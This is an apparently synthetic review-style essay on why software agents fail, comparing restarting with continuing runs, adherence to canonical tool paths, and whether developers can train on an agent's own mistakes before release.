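Comparing restarts with continuations tests how an agent's own history affects its chance of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking off, on software tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. They restored the files to their state at many points in 47 runs and had the agent continue several times from each point, using about 331 continuations per run. They used the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each point and find where starting afresh became better than continuing. They calculated from the recorded runs that restarting there raises the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, and real restarts confirmed the advantage.

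The same model therefore did better without its own history at those points. A fresh start removes the agent's text, its edits and all earlier tool output, so the 13-point gain can't be attributed to any one of them. The method is also limited because Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs exactly.

Their results also suggest that counting labeled mistakes is a poor way to estimate the self-produced share, because labels can include harmless steps and miss harmful ones. They asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run, following Rahman and colleagues' annotation rules. At 64 of the 95 marked steps that they tested, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. The same was true of 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had marked.

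*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that restarts usually hurt. It used 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents to simulate restarts under a fixed token budget. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of 224 settings. The main problem was the programs that decided when to restart. After 20,000 tokens, they did no better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, so they abandoned good runs as readily as bad ones. A restarted agent also had fewer tokens left.

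The two studies are compatible because Shen and colleagues restarted runs chosen because they had failed, at points found through hundreds of trials, while Srinivasan and colleagues restarted runs using the information a real monitor would have. In an ordinary run, an agent does better with its history than with a clean start. The history hurts in some runs, but nobody can yet reliably recognize those runs early.

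Srinivasan and colleagues also describe FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that stops unpromising runs but keeps their edits for the next attempt. With Qwen3.6-27B, the system raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits gave 66.8%. An agent can thus benefit from changes it made earlier, even in a run that was stopped. In the handover experiments, the edits lowered success, but a weaker model had made them.

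A fresh context may also change how an agent fails without making it succeed more often. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports this from 20 attempts per condition, which is too few to rule out a modest improvement in the success rate.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) offers a simple formula for the cost of trying again with a failed attempt still in the context. A task needs *T* tool calls, all of which must succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and ε₁ after a failed attempt, so the chances of success are

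$$(1-\varepsilon_0)^T \quad \text{and} \quad (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

*Feedback That Backfires* fits this model to SWE-bench Verified and reports a ratio ε₁/ε₀ of 7.1. With ten calls and an ε₀ of 1%, a clean attempt would succeed 90% of the time and a retry 48%. But agents fail first attempts mostly on hard tasks, where a retry in a clean context would often fail too. Unless the fit accounts for differences in task difficulty, the ratio overstates the effect of the failed attempt itself.

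### Leaving the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) controlled for task difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tool-use tasks that 22 models had each tried three times. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed.

Lee defined the canonical path of a task as the set of tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family. If a run uses the tools *U* and the canonical set is *C*, its adherence is

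$$\frac{|U \cap C|}{|U \cup C|}$$

In one task, the three canonical tools are for fetching data in a certain format, writing a file and declaring the work done. A run that used only the fetching tool and another tool for a second format would score 1/4, because the run and the canonical set have one tool in common out of four in total. On average, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task.

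An unusual call is one to a tool outside the canonical set. The rise of 22.7 percentage points after such a call, mentioned earlier, is from a baseline of 18.1%. Adherence was nearly the same in successful and failed runs for the first half of a run, and differed clearly only toward the end. Lee concludes that agents drift from the path gradually, with each departure making the next more likely, and that no single early decision determines the outcome.

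That may be right, but failure can also lower adherence. The canonical set often includes the tools that finish a task, and an agent that gets stuck never reaches them. This alone would produce a late difference. Unusual calls may also cluster because a detour takes several calls with the same tool, not because one departure causes the next. Lee compares runs with other successful runs, not with training data, so a departure from the path may be familiar to the model.

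Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs, so this is a statistical projection, and it assumes the new runs would follow the path as closely as successful runs do. The simulations by Srinivasan and colleagues give reason to doubt that the gain would hold under a fixed budget.

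### Can developers train on it before release?

A large self-produced share may be good news because developers could deal with more of the agent's unfamiliar input before release. They could run the model, collect its mistakes and their consequences, and train on them. They could not do the same for new things in the world, such as a software library that nobody has written yet.

Developers can sample the agent's own text using only the model and some tasks. The sample will contain common mistakes in proportion to how often the model makes them on those tasks. Sampling the states that the agent's actions cause is harder, because it requires a test environment that reacts as the real one would. A copy of a software project does this fairly well, but a simulated customer or market may not.

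It is more doubtful that the sample covers what happens in use. The previous section described two gaps: rare mistakes and runs longer than those in training. Switching models adds a third. Khraishi and colleagues note that commercial systems routinely switch models mid-conversation because of upgrades, outages or cost. The new model then continues text written by another model, which training on its own runs did not include. Developers could sample these handovers too, but even nine models would give them 72 ordered pairs to cover.

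Training on the sample also has to improve the agent. The evidence so far is that it does, though more by preventing early mistakes than by teaching the agent to recover after mistakes have accumulated.

The contrast in this argument between self-produced and outside novelty is too sharp, because developers can prepare for some outside novelty by varying the test environments, for example by renaming functions or withholding documentation. This gives a model practice with software it has never seen, although developers can't produce next year's software.

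The most serious objection is that the two sources are not independent. The probability of a whole run, given the request, is

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_{t=1}^{K} P_{\text{model}}(G_t \mid \text{context}) \times P_{\text{world}}(R_t \mid \text{context}, G_t)$$

Deployment changes the requests an agent receives and the responses it gets from its environment, so even an unchanged model writes different text and makes different mistakes. Suppose an agent misuses a function in one of every 1,000 runs during training. After release, a new version of the library renames the function, and every run that relies on the old name goes wrong. The agent produces these mistakes itself, but no amount of sampling before the change could have shown how common they would become.

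The consequences of a mistake can also differ between training and deployment. In training, an agent that deletes a database finds it restored at the start of the next run. In a company's live system, other programs may react to the missing data within seconds, and the agent must then work with the state they leave behind. The recovery steps it learned in training may no longer apply.

Despite this objection, the argument still holds for many of an agent's mistakes. Mistakes such as a slip in arithmetic or a file saved in the wrong folder depend little on anything new in the world, so developers can sample them in advance. For the rest, developers would have to collect runs after release and train again, much as DAgger does in each round. They could also estimate the extent of the problem by classifying the mistakes in training runs and real runs, then measuring what share of the real mistakes,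 and of the states that followed them, had no counterpart in training.
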